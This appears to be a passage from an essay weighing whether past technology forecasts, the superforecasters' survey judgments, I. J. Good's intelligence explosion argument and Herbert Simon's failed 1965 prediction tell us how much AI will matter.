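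A better comparison would list every technology that past experts ranked with electricity and count how many proved that important. No such list seems to exist. Someone compiling one from memory would think first of the railway and the computer and might forget the atomic aeroplane, so the experts would look more accurate than they were.

If Koselleck was right, people also announce new eras more easily than they once did, so an executive who says that AI changes everything is giving weaker evidence than Fichet did in 1471. This objection applies less to the surveys. The institute's panel could choose a lower level, for technologies like credit cards, and that was the superforecasters' most common choice at first. After nine months of further evidence, their most common choice was the level for electricity. People who merely enjoyed talking about revolutions would have chosen the higher level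 the first time.

People can be right that a technology matters but wrong about what it will do, as they were with atomic energy in 1945. Altman promises abundant energy, cures and perhaps the beginning of space colonization, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Some of these hopes could fail, as the hope for atomic cars did, even if AI permanently changes war, work or science.

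AI's own history of false alarms is a closer comparison to the present case than any cable. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues answer that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent one. Also in 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

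Those failures should make people cautious about predicted dates. They are weaker evidence about whether AI will matter, because forecasts of atomic energy also failed for decades before physicists found a way to release it. When Simon's prediction failed, computers could not hold a conversation or write a useful program from a description. Today's systems do both, though people still have to catch their mistakes.
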